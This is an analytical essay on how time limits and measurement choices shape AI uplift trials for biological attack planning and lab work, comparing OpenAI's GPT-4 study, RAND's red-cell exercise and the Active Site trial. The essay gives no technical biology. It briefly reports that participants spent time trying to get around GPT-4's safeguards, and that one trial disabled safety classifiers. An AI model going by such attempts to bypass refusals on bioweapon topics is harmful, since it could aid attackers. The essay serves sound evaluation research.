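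So each participant at OpenAI probably had two limits, the official one of five hours and a private one that was much shorter.

### How early stopping can create uplift

The formula from the previous section can show what private limits do to a trial. Suppose that people stop once further work earns them fewer than g points an hour, because it no longer seems worth the effort. Setting an arm's hourly gain, (P/τ) × e^(−T/τ), equal to g gives the stopping time:

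T = τ × ln(P/(gτ))

At that moment e^(−T/τ) equals gτ/P, so the score is

P × (1 − gτ/P) = P − gτ

If AI changes only the pace, from τ₁ to τ₂, both arms have the same plateau and their final scores differ by g × (τ₁ − τ₂). This difference depends on how easily people give up, not on the official time limit.

The numbers below are invented. Both arms plateau at 8 points on a single task, and AI shortens the pace from 30 minutes to 15.

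| People stop when gains fall to | Internet-only arm | AI-assisted arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points an hour | 21 minutes, 4.0 points | 21 minutes, 6.0 points | 2.0 |
| 4 points an hour | 42 minutes, 6.0 points | 31 minutes, 7.0 points | 1.0 |
| 2 points an hour | 62 minutes, 7.0 points | 42 minutes, 7.5 points | 0.5 |
| 1 point an hour | 83 minutes, 7.5 points | 52 minutes, 7.75 points | 0.25 |

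In the first row, AI doubles people's speed, but both arms spend the same time because the AI-assisted arm keeps working as long as it is still improving its answers. The whole benefit therefore appears in the score. OpenAI's results were similar, with somewhat better scores and no time saved, although the gains were smaller. Those results don't prove that GPT-4 made anyone faster, since a model that slightly improved people's answers without making them faster would produce the same pattern. But equal times are weak evidence of equal speed. *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* points out that the time someone takes to finish depends on both how fast they work and when they choose to stop.

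The last two rows give more reason to doubt that a limit is slack. Five tasks at 62 minutes each take 5.2 hours, so people that persistent would reach OpenAI's five-hour limit without AI but finish in about three and a half hours with it. Five hours can therefore be ample for casual participants but too short for determined ones, and the number of unfinished tasks shows only which kind took part.

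Real scores would rise less smoothly than they do in the formula. OpenAI's graders gave no credit for the advanced steps in a section of an answer if a basic step was missing. A participant who had left out a basic step could spend an hour adding detail and gain nothing, or notice the omission and gain several points at once. Using another hour could therefore raise some participants' scores much more than others'.

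One of OpenAI's observations suggests that effort affected the scores. AI-assisted answers were longer and included more relevant details. OpenAI suggests that this may be partly because people who search the web don't always write down a detail, even when they have found it and think it important. A language model produces long, detailed text with no extra effort from the user. Participants without one had two spare hours to write a fuller answer, but may often have seen no reason to.

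### Whether better pay would have helped

OpenAI paid its participants but doesn't report the terms, so it is unclear whether better answers earned more money. McCaslin and colleagues warn that proper incentives may have a "dramatic effect" on how participants perform in uplift studies.

There is little direct evidence of so large an effect. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering test questions with and without a chatbot, included one pilot without rewards for correct answers and another with them. Conversations were slightly longer in the pilot with rewards, and accuracy on mathematics questions was higher in 19 of 27 comparisons, but the overall improvement was only about 3 percentage points. However, short questions with one right answer leave little room for extra effort. A research task with a ten-point rubric leaves much more, so paying for results could help more there. Nobody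 has measured this benefit in a biology trial with an internet-only arm.

Money may also be a poor substitute for what drives an attacker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, in discussing how large trials should be, gives the example of a highly dedicated actor with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure. Such a person would have about a 60% chance of still trying after 50 failures. With a 20% chance of giving up each time, more than half of people would have quit after four. The 1% is an assumption, but it illustrates how different the people who sign up for a trial may be from the person the trial is about. This problem remains even with long time limits. Zhang and colleagues, for example, relied on their participants' honest effort.

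### Time spent on refusals

The AI-assisted students used the standard GPT-4, which sometimes refused to answer, and OpenAI noticed that they spent "a non-trivial amount of time" trying to get around its safeguards. OpenAI doesn't report how many minutes this took, but it searched the conversations for refusals and found them in 30 student conversations (about 10%) and 3 expert conversations (about 1%).

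In a second count, OpenAI used GPT-4 to identify refusals or errors and found them in 28 responses from the student group and 17 from the expert group. That is less than a twofold gap, compared with a tenfold gap in the first count. Both counts include technical faults such as dropped connections, which may explain some of the expert cases, since the experts' research-only model was supposed not to refuse. The students clearly had more refusals or errors, but how many more is uncertain.

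With two hours to spare, the students could in principle have made up any time they lost to refusals, unless they had set themselves a shorter limit. A student who plans to spend half an hour on a task and loses ten minutes to refusals has twenty left for the answer, however much official time remains. Refusals could therefore have lowered the students' scores without lengthening their sessions, and the median student did take only about eight minutes longer than the median expert.

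Every expert in the AI-assisted arm had the research-only model and every student had the standard one, which complicates the comparison of 0.88 points with 0.25. Experts may have gained more from GPT-4 because they knew what to ask or because their version answered, and the trial cannot separate the two explanations. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a better design that OpenAI used later that year. Both experts and novices were randomly assigned to the internet, to GPT-4o or to a research-only GPT-4o that did not refuse. Comparing the two GPT-4o arms within each group isolates the effect of refusals, including the time lost to them.

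### Finding out whether a limit binds

OpenAI conceded that a malicious actor would face no five-hour limit and suggested looking for ways to give future participants more time. It also pointed out that only two people had failed to finish. That does little to resolve the problem, because an attacker would have more hours than these participants and would also be willing to use them, and a longer session would give participants the extra hours without making them more willing to use them.

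Testing companies can find out whether a time limit matters by varying it at random. On the SAT, an American university admissions test, Bridgeman and colleagues gave some people 35 questions in half an hour and others 23, and found little or no difference in how well they did. That is good evidence that the standard time was enough. But in an experiment on the American medical licensing examination, described in the foreword to Margolis and Feinberg's book, people scored higher with more time, and the weakest candidates benefited most. If that pattern carried over to biology trials, extra hours would tend to help the arm with the lower scores and narrow the measured uplift. It may not carry over, since a novice with no idea where to look can waste the extra hours too.

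Varying the limit alone would be of little use in a trial like OpenAI's, because people who stop at three hours under a five-hour limit will mostly stop at three hours under an eight-hour one. A method from 1923 suits the problem better. Ruch and Koerth gave 122 people an army intelligence test and had them write in black pencil for the standard time, in blue for the same time again, and in red for as long as they liked, giving three scores per person. Researchers could do the same in an uplift trial by saving each answer when the participant declares it finished, then paying everyone to work on it for another hour. If the second version scored no higher in either arm, people had stopped near their plateau. If the internet-only arm gained more than the AI-assisted arm, some of the original uplift came from people without AI giving up sooner.

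The five-hour limit has remained in use since OpenAI's GPT-4 study. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a single plan, five times as long per task as OpenAI's participants had. They could use only the AI model assigned to them, either Beam or a rival, Kimi K3. The report concludes that neither model materially helped novices, but acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. The trial had no internet-only arm as a baseline for that conclusion, so it can show whether one model helped novices more than the other within five hours, but not whether either helped more than a search engine would have.

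## RAND's eighty hours over seven weeks, compared with OpenAI's sessions

RAND, an American policy research institute, allowed each participant sixteen times as long as OpenAI did. RAND ran its exercise first, in the summer of 2023, and announced the result in *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a newsletter item dated 25 January. OpenAI's study followed on 31 January. RAND found no sign that AI helped, while OpenAI found small gains that could have been due to chance. The extra hours in RAND's trial may have wiped out AI's advantage, but the two trials differ in so many other ways that the evidence for this is thin.

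### How RAND ran the exercise

Mouton and colleagues organised researchers into 12 teams of three, called red cells, and asked each to play a malicious group and write a plan for a biological attack. RAND suggested that each cell include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. Each of the four scenarios set out the attacker's aims, the location and the available resources. Three cells worked on each scenario, one with only the web and two with the web plus one of two AI models, which the report calls LLM A and LLM B.

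Three extra cells, all using AI, worked on the third scenario. Two "crimson" cells had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. One "black" cell knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations. Altogether 45 researchers took part, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that also wrote OpenAI's tasks.

RAND's cap of 80 hours per member comes to a little over 11 hours a week if spread evenly over the seven weeks. Its 15 cells could each have worked 240 person-hours, or 3,600 in total. OpenAI's 100 participants could have worked 500 hours in total and, judging by the median times, worked a little over 300.

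The RAND figures are upper bounds. RAND collected activity logs and interviewed the cells, but did not report how many hours anyone worked in either the text or the notes. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the cap limited anyone's work.

### A small difference between few teams

Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the biological and operational scores into a single viability score using their geometric mean, the square root of their product.

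| Scenario | Internet only | LLM A | LLM B | Average with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 | 4.18 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 | 2.81 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 3.30 |

The AI-assisted red cells averaged 3.30 and the internet-only cells 3.52, a difference of −0.22 (p = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Cells using LLM A did slightly better than the internet-only cells and those using LLM B did worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. None of the plans came near the satisfactory part of the scale, so a floor effect may have hidden some of the difference between arms.

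The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI of about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so RAND's data are consistent with AI having made the plans considerably worse or having improved them by most of a point. Mouton and colleagues estimate that the trial could have detected a difference of about 1.0, and that detecting one of 0.22 would have taken ten times as many cells. That multiple looks too low, because the sample a trial needs usually grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected, which here gives about twenty times as many.

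Long time limits make such a sample very expensive. Ten times as many red cells would be 120, and at 240 person-hours each they could work up to 28,800 hours, roughly 15 years of full-time work for one person. At the $100 an hour that Walsh reports OpenAI paid its experts, the participants' time alone would cost up to $2.9 million. RAND's suggestions for future trials included reducing the time required of each participant.

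Each scenario had only one internet-only cell, so a single team's habits could also shift the result considerably. The internet-only cell in scenario 4 scored lowest of the four, and it was the only one of the 15 cells to spend the first page of its plan disputing its scenario's premise. Mouton and colleagues suspect that it underperformed. Without scenario 4, the AI-assisted cells would trail by nearly 0.6 points instead of 0.22, though dropping a scenario after seeing the results would be bad practice.

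### What the loose schedule added

OpenAI's participants worked in sessions. RAND's cells had seven weeks and the report describes no fixed sessions, so members had to fit the work around their other duties. Mouton and colleagues list members' differing deadlines, commitments and knowledge of the field as reasons why the cells' approaches and results differed. They say these differences hinder a fair comparison and would like to remove them from future exercises.

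If one member of a cell works 80 hours and the other two work 40 each, the cell has 160 person-hours, a third less than a cell at the cap. Members who work on different days also have to spend some of their hours telling each other what they have done. A cell that leaves most of the work to the last fortnight has less time to notice its mistakes. RAND assigned the cells at random, so these differences in schedule favour neither arm on average. But random assignment evens out such differences only over many teams, and RAND had four internet-only cells and eight AI-assisted ones.

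In a later laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues instead put everyone on a fixed daily timetable. This gives a much better record of how much time each participant had, but it is less like how a group of conspirators would work, since they would presumably have jobs and miss some meetings.

The black cell shows a drawback of a flexible calendar. RAND added it after seeing that the red cells were having trouble getting useful help from the models, so it started and finished later than the rest. It had the highest viability score of the 15 cells, 5.24, compared with 3.57 for the internet-only cell in the same scenario. But because it finished late, only four experts scored its plan instead of eight, and the plan did not go through formal adjudication.

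The experts first marked the plans on their own and then met for two days. For each plan, the expert with the lowest mark explained it first, then the expert with the highest, and the others added points that nobody had raised. Everyone then submitted a final mark. This adjudication lowered the scores of the other plans by more than 0.5 on average, over twice the measured difference between the arms.

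Subtracting half a point from each of the black cell's two component scores (5.50 and 5.00) gives a viability of about 4.7. The cell would then rank second, behind the LLM A cell in scenario 2 (5.11), but would still be more than a point above the internet-only cell in its own scenario. The late finish therefore probably explains why the black cell ranked first, but not most of its lead over the internet-only cell.

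The black cell's score is also weak evidence in favour of AI. Mouton and colleagues examined the cell's chat logs and talked to its members, and concluded that the biological part of its plan owed its score mainly to diligent reading of published research. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a commenter suggested that people skilled with language models may also be creative planners, or that the result was just noise in who ended up in which cell. With one team, there is no way to choose between these explanations. The two crimson cells, which also had AI, scored 2.12 and 1.25, but RAND had no crimson or black cells without AI for comparison.

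### What the cells said about time

In interviews with RAND, the LLM A cell in scenario 1 said that the model "just saves time" and had nothing that was not already in the literature, but other cells thought they had lost time. LLM A refused many detailed questions, which sent its users back to the search engine. LLM B answered more readily, but it gave its useful answers in small pieces, and one of its cells wished it were faster. Another found that the longer they worked with it, the more fact-checking they had to do. A third suspected that it had slowed them down, and thought the overall effect might be neutral once they had verified the answers.

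| Scenario | Model | What the cell reported | Score compared with the internet-only cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLM A | Saved time but added nothing new | −0.34 |
| 1 | LLM B | Provided the information they needed | −1.23 |
| 2 | LLM A | More success with the internet | +0.79 |
| 2 | LLM B | Strong answers that took too long to get | −1.08 |
| 3 | LLM A | Hard to use, so they went back to Google | −1.20 |
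| 3 | LLM B | Forthcoming, but needed more and more checking | −0.33 |
| 4 | LLM A | Refused a lot, and they confirmed answers with Google | +1.23 |
| 4 | LLM B | May have slowed them down | +0.38 |

The cells' opinions of their models were a poor guide to their scores. All three cells that outscored their internet-only counterpart had complained about the model in some way, while the LLM B cell in scenario 1 was pleased with its model and got the lowest score of the 12 red cells. Eight teams is a small sample, but Mouton and colleagues raise the possibility that some LLM B cells accepted inaccurate information without checking it. If so, a cell that distrusted its model and went back to published papers would have done better, despite spending more hours.

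These remarks are also the report's only evidence about speed, since nobody measured how long a cell took to reach any point in its plan. A participant's impression that a tool saved time is weak evidence that it did, especially when the work was spread over seven weeks and some of the time went to checking.

### Where a time saving goes

If the cell in scenario 1 was right that its model saved time, its members could have used that time in several ways, and RAND's design would not have detected the saving in most of them.

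If the model saved the members time, they might have worked fewer hours. The benefit would then appear in the hours used, which the report does not give. They might instead have spent the saved hours checking the model's answers, leaving no net saving. Or they might have used the hours to improve their plan. Whether that raises the score depends on how much the plan was still improving near the end.

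The formula used earlier for scores over time can put numbers on this. A cell that saves s hours by hour T is where it would otherwise have been at hour T + s. The extra score is the difference between those two points on the curve:

P × e^(−T/τ) × (1 − e^(−s/τ))

Suppose the plateau P is 4 points, the pace τ is 20 hours per member, and the model saves each member 10 hours. If the cell submits its plan after 20 hours each, the saving raises its score by 0.58 points. After 40 hours the gain is 0.21, and after 80 hours it is only 0.03. The model saves the same amount of time in all three cases, but by hour 80 the internet-only cell has had time to do the same work.

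If the task is slower, with a pace of 80 hours, a 10-hour saving still adds 0.17 points to the final score, but RAND's 12 red cells could detect only differences of about 1.0 or more. A long schedule also hides the effect of time that cells lost to refusals and slow output. With a pace of 20 hours, losing 10 of the 80 hours lowers the final score by about 0.05 points.

RAND's way of combining scores can also make time savings harder to detect. Viability is the geometric mean of the biology and operations scores, so a cell gains much more by improving the weaker half of its plan. The LLM A cell in scenario 3 scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, for a viability of 2.37. One more point for operations would have raised this to 2.62, while one more point for biology would have raised it to 3.18. Mouton and colleagues think that this cell concentrated on operations at the expense of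 biology. If a model saves a team time on the half it already does well, and the team spends that time polishing the same half, its final score will rise little.

This is a reasonable measure. An attack plan can't work if half of it is unworkable, and a group with months to prepare may not care whether planning took 50 hours or 80. But it means RAND's null result is only about the quality of finished plans. A defender who hopes to notice a plot before it is complete would also want to know how much sooner the plan was ready with AI.

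### The two trials side by side

| | RAND | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 80 hours per person | 5 hours per person |
| Schedule | Seven weeks, no fixed sessions described | One supervised session |
| People | 45, in 15 cells of three | 100, working alone |
| Task | One open-ended attack plan | Five set questions on separate stages |
| Human effort per scored answer | Up to 240 person-hours | About 20 to 30 minutes |
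| Scoring | Eight experts, 1 to 9 for feasibility, with discussion | Rubric, 1 to 10, with one expert marking and a second confirming |
| AI models | One of two unnamed models, both with safeguards | GPT-4: research-only version for experts, standard version for students |
| Finishing | Hours worked not reported | 98 of 100 finished within the limit |
| Difference with AI | −0.22 in viability | +0.88 (experts) and +0.25 (students) in accuracy |

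OpenAI suggested that its conclusion might differ from RAND's because of its research-only GPT-4, larger sample, scoring rubric and task design, which had participants work individually instead of in teams and for a "significantly shorter duration". It did not claim to know how much each factor mattered.

Hours per scored answer differ much more than the time limits do. An OpenAI participant spent about half an hour on an answer, and a RAND cell could spend up to 240 person-hours, about 480 times as much. The tasks also required different scoring. Walsh observes that a single set scenario makes it practical for one or two people to mark 100 responses, while RAND's more open-ended task, which makes the findings more general, needed a panel of experts to score 15 plans.

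### How much the hours explain

Time limits could explain why OpenAI's short trial found a gain and RAND's long one found none, since an advantage in speed alone would produce this pattern. The remark about saving time but finding nothing new also fits this explanation.

However, the two trials may not disagree. RAND's scale has eight steps from bottom to top and OpenAI's has nine, so the experts' gain of 0.88 corresponds to about 0.78 on RAND's scale and the students' 0.25 to about 0.22. Both fall within RAND's interval of −1.2 to +0.8, though the experts' figure is just below the upper limit. The conversion is crude, because accuracy on a set question and the viability of a whole plan are different things. Even so, two trials measuring the same benefit could easily have produced these results.

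RAND's cells also may not have had more time relative to the pace of the work, which is what matters in the formula, because a whole plan is much slower work than one question. Suppose that people with only the web have a pace of 15 minutes on one of OpenAI's questions and 40 hours on RAND's plan. Half an hour on the question and 80 hours on the plan are then both twice the pace. If AI halves the pace in both trials, the AI-assisted arm will lead by about 12% of the plateau in each, despite the sixteenfold difference in time limits.

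These paces are invented, and RAND's actual pace could have been much faster. A low score, such as 3.5 out of 9, doesn't show whether a cell needed more time or couldn't do any better. Mouton and colleagues allow that a group with more time, skills, resources or motivation might benefit from a model.

Model access explains the difference between the two studies' results at least as well as time does. OpenAI's largest gain came from the experts with the research-only GPT-4, while RAND's cells, like OpenAI's students, had models with safeguards, and several complained about refusals. Comparing RAND's cells with OpenAI's students removes some of the difference in access and leaves a gap of about 0.4 points on RAND's scale, well within the uncertainty of RAND's figure alone. But the students and the cells differed in most other respects, so this comparison weakens the case that time explains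 the difference but does not refute it.

Readers can't check whether the two trials used the same model, because RAND withheld the names of LLM A and LLM B to avoid suggesting that the results described the risk or quality of a particular product. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the RAND trial as a test of GPT-4, but RAND's report does not confirm this. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The trials are easier to compare than they look if LLM A or LLM B was GPT-4; otherwise, the difference in results could come from the models themselves.

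Working in teams may also have reduced the uplift RAND measured. Even in an internet-only cell, a member without a biology background could ask a colleague who had one. OpenAI's participants worked alone, so for a student in the AI-assisted arm the model may have been the closest substitute for a knowledgeable colleague. But three people can check a model's claims more thoroughly than one, which should make the AI more useful. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was in a cell mattered more than whether it had AI. Walsh makes the same point about the black cell.

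The form of the answers in OpenAI's trial probably favoured AI, because the rubric could reward the extra detail in AI-assisted answers. RAND's experts judged whether a whole plan would work, and extra detail does little to help a plan with a serious flaw. This difference in scoring would remain even if both trials had been the same length.

The longer schedule may explain part of the contrast, but the two trials don't show that it does. RAND could have learned more about this by saving a draft from each cell after its members had worked five hours each. Experts could then have scored the drafts and final plans on the same scale, comparing the same teams and models at both points. Time would be a good explanation if the AI-assisted cells had led at five hours and lost that lead by the end, but there would have to be another explanation if they had been level with the other cells throughout.

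Both results concern models from 2023. In a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that newer models can already guide motivated users. A repeat of the exercise with current models might find a clear advantage at 80 hours, in which case the earlier null result would have been due mostly to the older models' limitations.

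Adding a second session doesn't automatically separate the effect of extra time from the effect of AI either. Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had some non-experts write an attack plan on one day without a model and revise it on a second day with one. They call the improvement "revisionist uplift". Some of it may come from the extra time, because people often improve a plan when they get another day to work on it, and the study had no group that spent the second day revising with only the web. Their other measure avoids this problem by comparing people who wrote a plan from scratch with a model on the first day and people who did so without one.

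## Whether AI makes participants faster, and how to measure it

One of RAND's cells said its model saved time, but RAND did not time its cells. OpenAI timed its participants and found no saving, but participants decided for themselves when an answer was good enough, so the times partly reflect how long they were willing to keep working. A better test of speed would set a fixed standard for the work and record when each person reaches it. Some people never reach the standard on hard tasks, and how researchers count them can determine the result.

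### Counting the people who never finish

Suppose four people in each arm attempt a task in a session that ends after 5 hours. Three people in the internet-only arm finish, after 2, 3 and 4 hours, and three in the AI-assisted arm finish, after 1, 2 and 3 hours. The fourth person in each arm is still working when the session ends. Completion is 75% in both arms, so the final completion rates show no uplift, even though the AI-assisted arm was faster.

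Averaging the times of only the people who finished can make AI appear to slow people down when it doesn't. Here the average is 3 hours without AI and 2 hours with it, which points in the right direction but leaves out the fourth person in each arm. Suppose instead that AI does nothing for the three able people, who still take 2, 3 and 4 hours, but lets the fourth finish after 4.8. The average among finishers then rises from 3 hours to 3.45, an apparent slowdown of 27 minutes. The more weak participants a tool helps to finish, the more slow times it adds to its own arm's average.

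Anyone still working at 5 hours has a censored time, so the researchers cannot calculate the true average for either arm. If the fourth internet-only person in the first example would have needed 6 hours and the fourth AI-assisted person 20, the true averages would be 3.75 and 6.5 hours, and AI would have slowed the group down. *Estimation of Heterogeneous Restricted Mean Survival Time Using Random Forest* formally splits the average into a part inside the observed period and a part beyond it, which data from inside the period cannot supply.

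The *restricted mean time* avoids the problem by measuring everyone's time only up to the same fixed cut-off. Participants who finish by then contribute their own times, and everyone else contributes the cut-off.

Internet-only arm: (2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 4 = 3.5 hours

AI-assisted arm: (1 + 2 + 3 + 5) / 4 = 2.75 hours

Within the first 5 hours, AI saved participants 45 minutes on average. In the example with the rescued participant, the restricted mean falls from 3.5 to 3.45 hours, as it should.

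The same figures come from a cumulative completion curve, which plots the share of each arm that has finished by each moment.

| Hours worked | Internet-only arm finished | AI-assisted arm finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 75% | 75% |

The restricted mean is the area above this curve, up to the cut-off. In the AI-assisted arm, everyone is unfinished for the first hour, 75% for the second, 50% for the third and 25% for the last two, so the restricted mean is 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + (2 × 0.25) = 2.75 hours. *Sample Size Recalculation in Adaptive Group Sequential Study Designs* explains that the difference between two arms' restricted means is the area between their curves. *Restricted mean survival time* (Royston and Parmar, 2013) describes the equivalent for medical trials, where the event is usually a death and the area is under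 a survival curve. A longer restricted mean is better for patients, but a shorter one is better for people trying to finish a task.

People who leave partway through also have censored times. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way of drawing these curves, counts someone who leaves in week three as still working until that day, then drops them from the calculation. This assumes that leavers would have finished at the same rate as the people who stayed. If they left because they were failing, the curve overstates the share of their arm that would finish by a given time.

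Royston and Parmar proposed the restricted mean as an alternative to the *hazard ratio*, the usual summary in medicine. For tasks, the hazard ratio compares the rates at which people still working in each arm finish. A single ratio describes the whole trial only if it stays constant over time; otherwise it blends periods that differ. With AI, the ratio may well change. In the earlier example, AI shortens the pace from 4 hours to 2, and the 80% plateau can be read as the share of people who would ever solve the task. At the start, people with AI finish at twice the rate of people without it. By hour ten, almost everyone in the AI-assisted arm who can solve the task has done so, and people still working in the internet-only arm finish at nearly five times the rate of those in the AI-assisted arm.

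The example also shows what the restricted mean adds in a long trial.

| Cut-off | Lead in share finished with AI | Time saved with AI (restricted mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 16 percentage points | 0.8 hours |
| 10 hours | 6 percentage points | 1.3 hours |
| 80 hours | 0 | 1.6 hours |

After 80 hours, the benefit of AI appears in the completion times but not in the final results. Researchers can therefore detect a speed advantage even with a generous time limit, as long as they measure completion times as well as final scores.

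Long cut-offs make the measure noisier, though. With a cut-off of 80 hours, everyone who fails counts as 80 hours. In an arm of 25 people, one extra failure raises the average by about three hours, roughly twice the saving the researchers are trying to detect.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

The Active Site trial by Hong and colleagues offers the best chance to apply these tools to biology, because it used instrument readings to determine when a task was complete. It ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 with 153 people, 76 in the internet-only arm and 77 in the AI-assisted arm. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half had a background in a biological subject.

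All participants received four hours of training in using language models before random assignment, so both arms had the same training. The AI-assisted arm had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

Participants worked alone on five tasks: accurate pipetting, cell culture, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production formed the core sequence, and the main outcome was completing all three. Staff told participants the goal of each task but not the method. Participants chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Two couriers collected samples under coded names, and staff tested the two arms' samples together, so that the assessors wouldn't know who had AI.

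Participants initially had to pass a pipetting task before starting the others, but so few passed at first that the researchers introduced an easier standard for moving on on the second day. Anyone who still fell short on the tenth day could start other tasks while continuing to attempt the pipetting. Virus production required success at cell culture, and the RNA task opened only at session 23. For much of the trial, participants had several tasks open at once and decided how to divide the day among them.

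Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues tested only whether AI helped and found no evidence that it did (P = 0.759). They had planned for completion rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task of this kind was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both slight harm and a large benefit, although it appears unlikely that AI tripled people's chances.

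The table gives the results for each task. The restricted means are as published. The completion shares for pipetting, DNA assembly, virus production and RNA measurement are calculated from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | Cut-off (days) | Finished, internet-only | Finished, AI-assisted | Restricted mean, internet-only (days) | Restricted mean, AI-assisted (days) | Difference (days) | P value |
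|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 53.2 | 78% | 82% | 14.5 | 11.3 | −3.25 | 0.36 |
| Cell culture | 53.2 | 55.3% | 68.8% | 39.3 | 33.3 | −6.02 | 0.02 |
| DNA assembly | 44.4 | 18% | 16% | 41.8 | 42.2 | +0.41 | 0.68 |
| Virus production | 39.4 | 12% | 18% | 37.0 | 35.6 | −1.41 | 0.29 |
| RNA measurement | 23.4 | 7% | 10% | 22.9 | 22.1 | −0.77 | 0.18 |
| Core sequence | 53.0 | 6.6% | 5.2% | 51.9 | 52.0 | +0.11 | 0.88 |

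### Six days sooner on cell culture

Participants with AI finished cell culture about six days sooner on average, with a 95% interval of about one to eleven days. The cut-offs are in calendar days, and participants came in on weekdays, so six days amounts to a little over four sessions, or about 17 hours in the laboratory.

The difference in final success was 13.6 percentage points, just short of the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). That P value comes from a test for a benefit only, while the P value of 0.02 for time allows for an effect in either direction. The evidence on time is therefore stronger, relative to the evidence on success, than the two P values suggest. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the gap in success was wider, 79.7% against 62.5%, and significant (P = 0.025). But AI may have affected who kept attending, so the figure for all participants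 is more reliable.

The six-day reduction in the restricted mean combines two effects, because the mean falls both when more people finish and when finishers take less time. If 55.3% of the internet-only arm finished and the restricted mean was 39.3 days, finishers took about 28 days on average. The same calculation gives about 24 days for finishers with AI. If AI had only raised the share of people finishing, the restricted mean would have fallen by about 3.4 days, so a little over half of the gain reflects additional finishers and the rest reflects faster ones. This split is approximate because the calculation treats people who left early as if they had worked to the end, whereas Hong and colleagues censored their times.

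A likely reason participants with AI finished sooner is that they needed fewer attempts, a median of three against four in the internet-only arm. Cells take days to grow regardless of the advice, so each restart adds days. The time saved may therefore have come from one fewer failed attempt and had little to do with how fast participants worked at the bench.

The six-day estimate of the AI-assisted arm's advantage is more trustworthy than the two-week difference in median time to complete cell culture. Half of the AI-assisted arm had finished by day 31, and half of the internet-only arm by day 45. But barely more than half of the internet-only arm finished at all, so its median depends on a few people near the end of the trial, and the upper end of its confidence interval lies beyond the data.

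Pipetting is arguably the clearest case of a generous time limit hiding a speed advantage. Half the AI-assisted arm had passed after about two days, and half the internet-only arm after about three. The median number of attempts was five with AI and eight without. By the end there was no real difference, with 82% of the AI arm and 78% of the internet-only arm having passed. A log-rank test, which compares the two completion curves over their whole length, favoured AI (P = 0.016), though this test was also one-sided and could only detect a benefit.

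The restricted mean time for pipetting did not show a significant gain from AI. Most people passed within days, but the cut-off was 53 days, so the roughly one in five who never passed accounted for most of the average. A ten-day cut-off would probably have been far more sensitive. Choosing a cut-off after seeing the curves would not give a sound test, so future researchers would do well to set one for each task in advance, based on how long a pilot group takes.

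Eight weeks was a tight limit for the remaining tasks. Only about 10% of the AI-assisted arm completed the RNA task, so even if they had all finished the moment it opened, the arm's restricted mean completion time would have been just 2.4 days below the cut-off. The lack of a significant time saving on the three hardest tasks is therefore almost no evidence about whether AI made people faster at them.

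### Progress short of finishing

Hong and colleagues also looked for a speed advantage by dividing the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps and counting how many people reached each one. The AI-assisted arm was ahead at every step except the last one in DNA assembly. In a statistical model of how far people got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

Twenty-one out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps within a task are in order. A person who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four, so an early lead carries through to the later steps. Counting four tasks would be more accurate than counting 22 separate results. Still, the differences in all four tasks are in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real if modest benefit.

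On the DNA assembly task, participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to have requested the correct ones. The models often gave wrong answers on this task. A trial that timed the first correct request, rather than the first request of any kind, would have found little or no speed advantage. The early steps in the count of 22 need the same caution, because the first step of each task was only the participant's own report of having started it.

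### How much weight the six days can bear

Completion times in this trial depended on how participants divided their time among all their tasks. Someone who completed cell culture on day 25 may have worked quickly or may have put off DNA assembly. Hong and colleagues therefore treat completion time as a rough measure of overall efficiency, not a direct measure of speed on one task. If AI led people to put cell culture first, for example because it gave them usable instructions there and poor ones for DNA assembly, part of the six-day difference would reflect a change in priorities. The trial recorded how long people spent in each application and website, but that would not capture hours at the bench. A cleaner measurement would need observers or video to log which task each person was working on.

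Cell culture was also the only significant result among six comparisons of restricted means. Even if AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be about one in four. The Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used would lower the threshold to about 0.008, and the cell culture result, at p = 0.02, would not be significant. Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons among the task success rates, arguing that each task tests a distinct skill. They specified the time analyses in advance but labelled them exploratory.

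Success, number of attempts and time all support the result for cell culture. These measures are not independent, since people who need fewer attempts finish sooner, but a fluke in a single measure would be less likely to produce this agreement.

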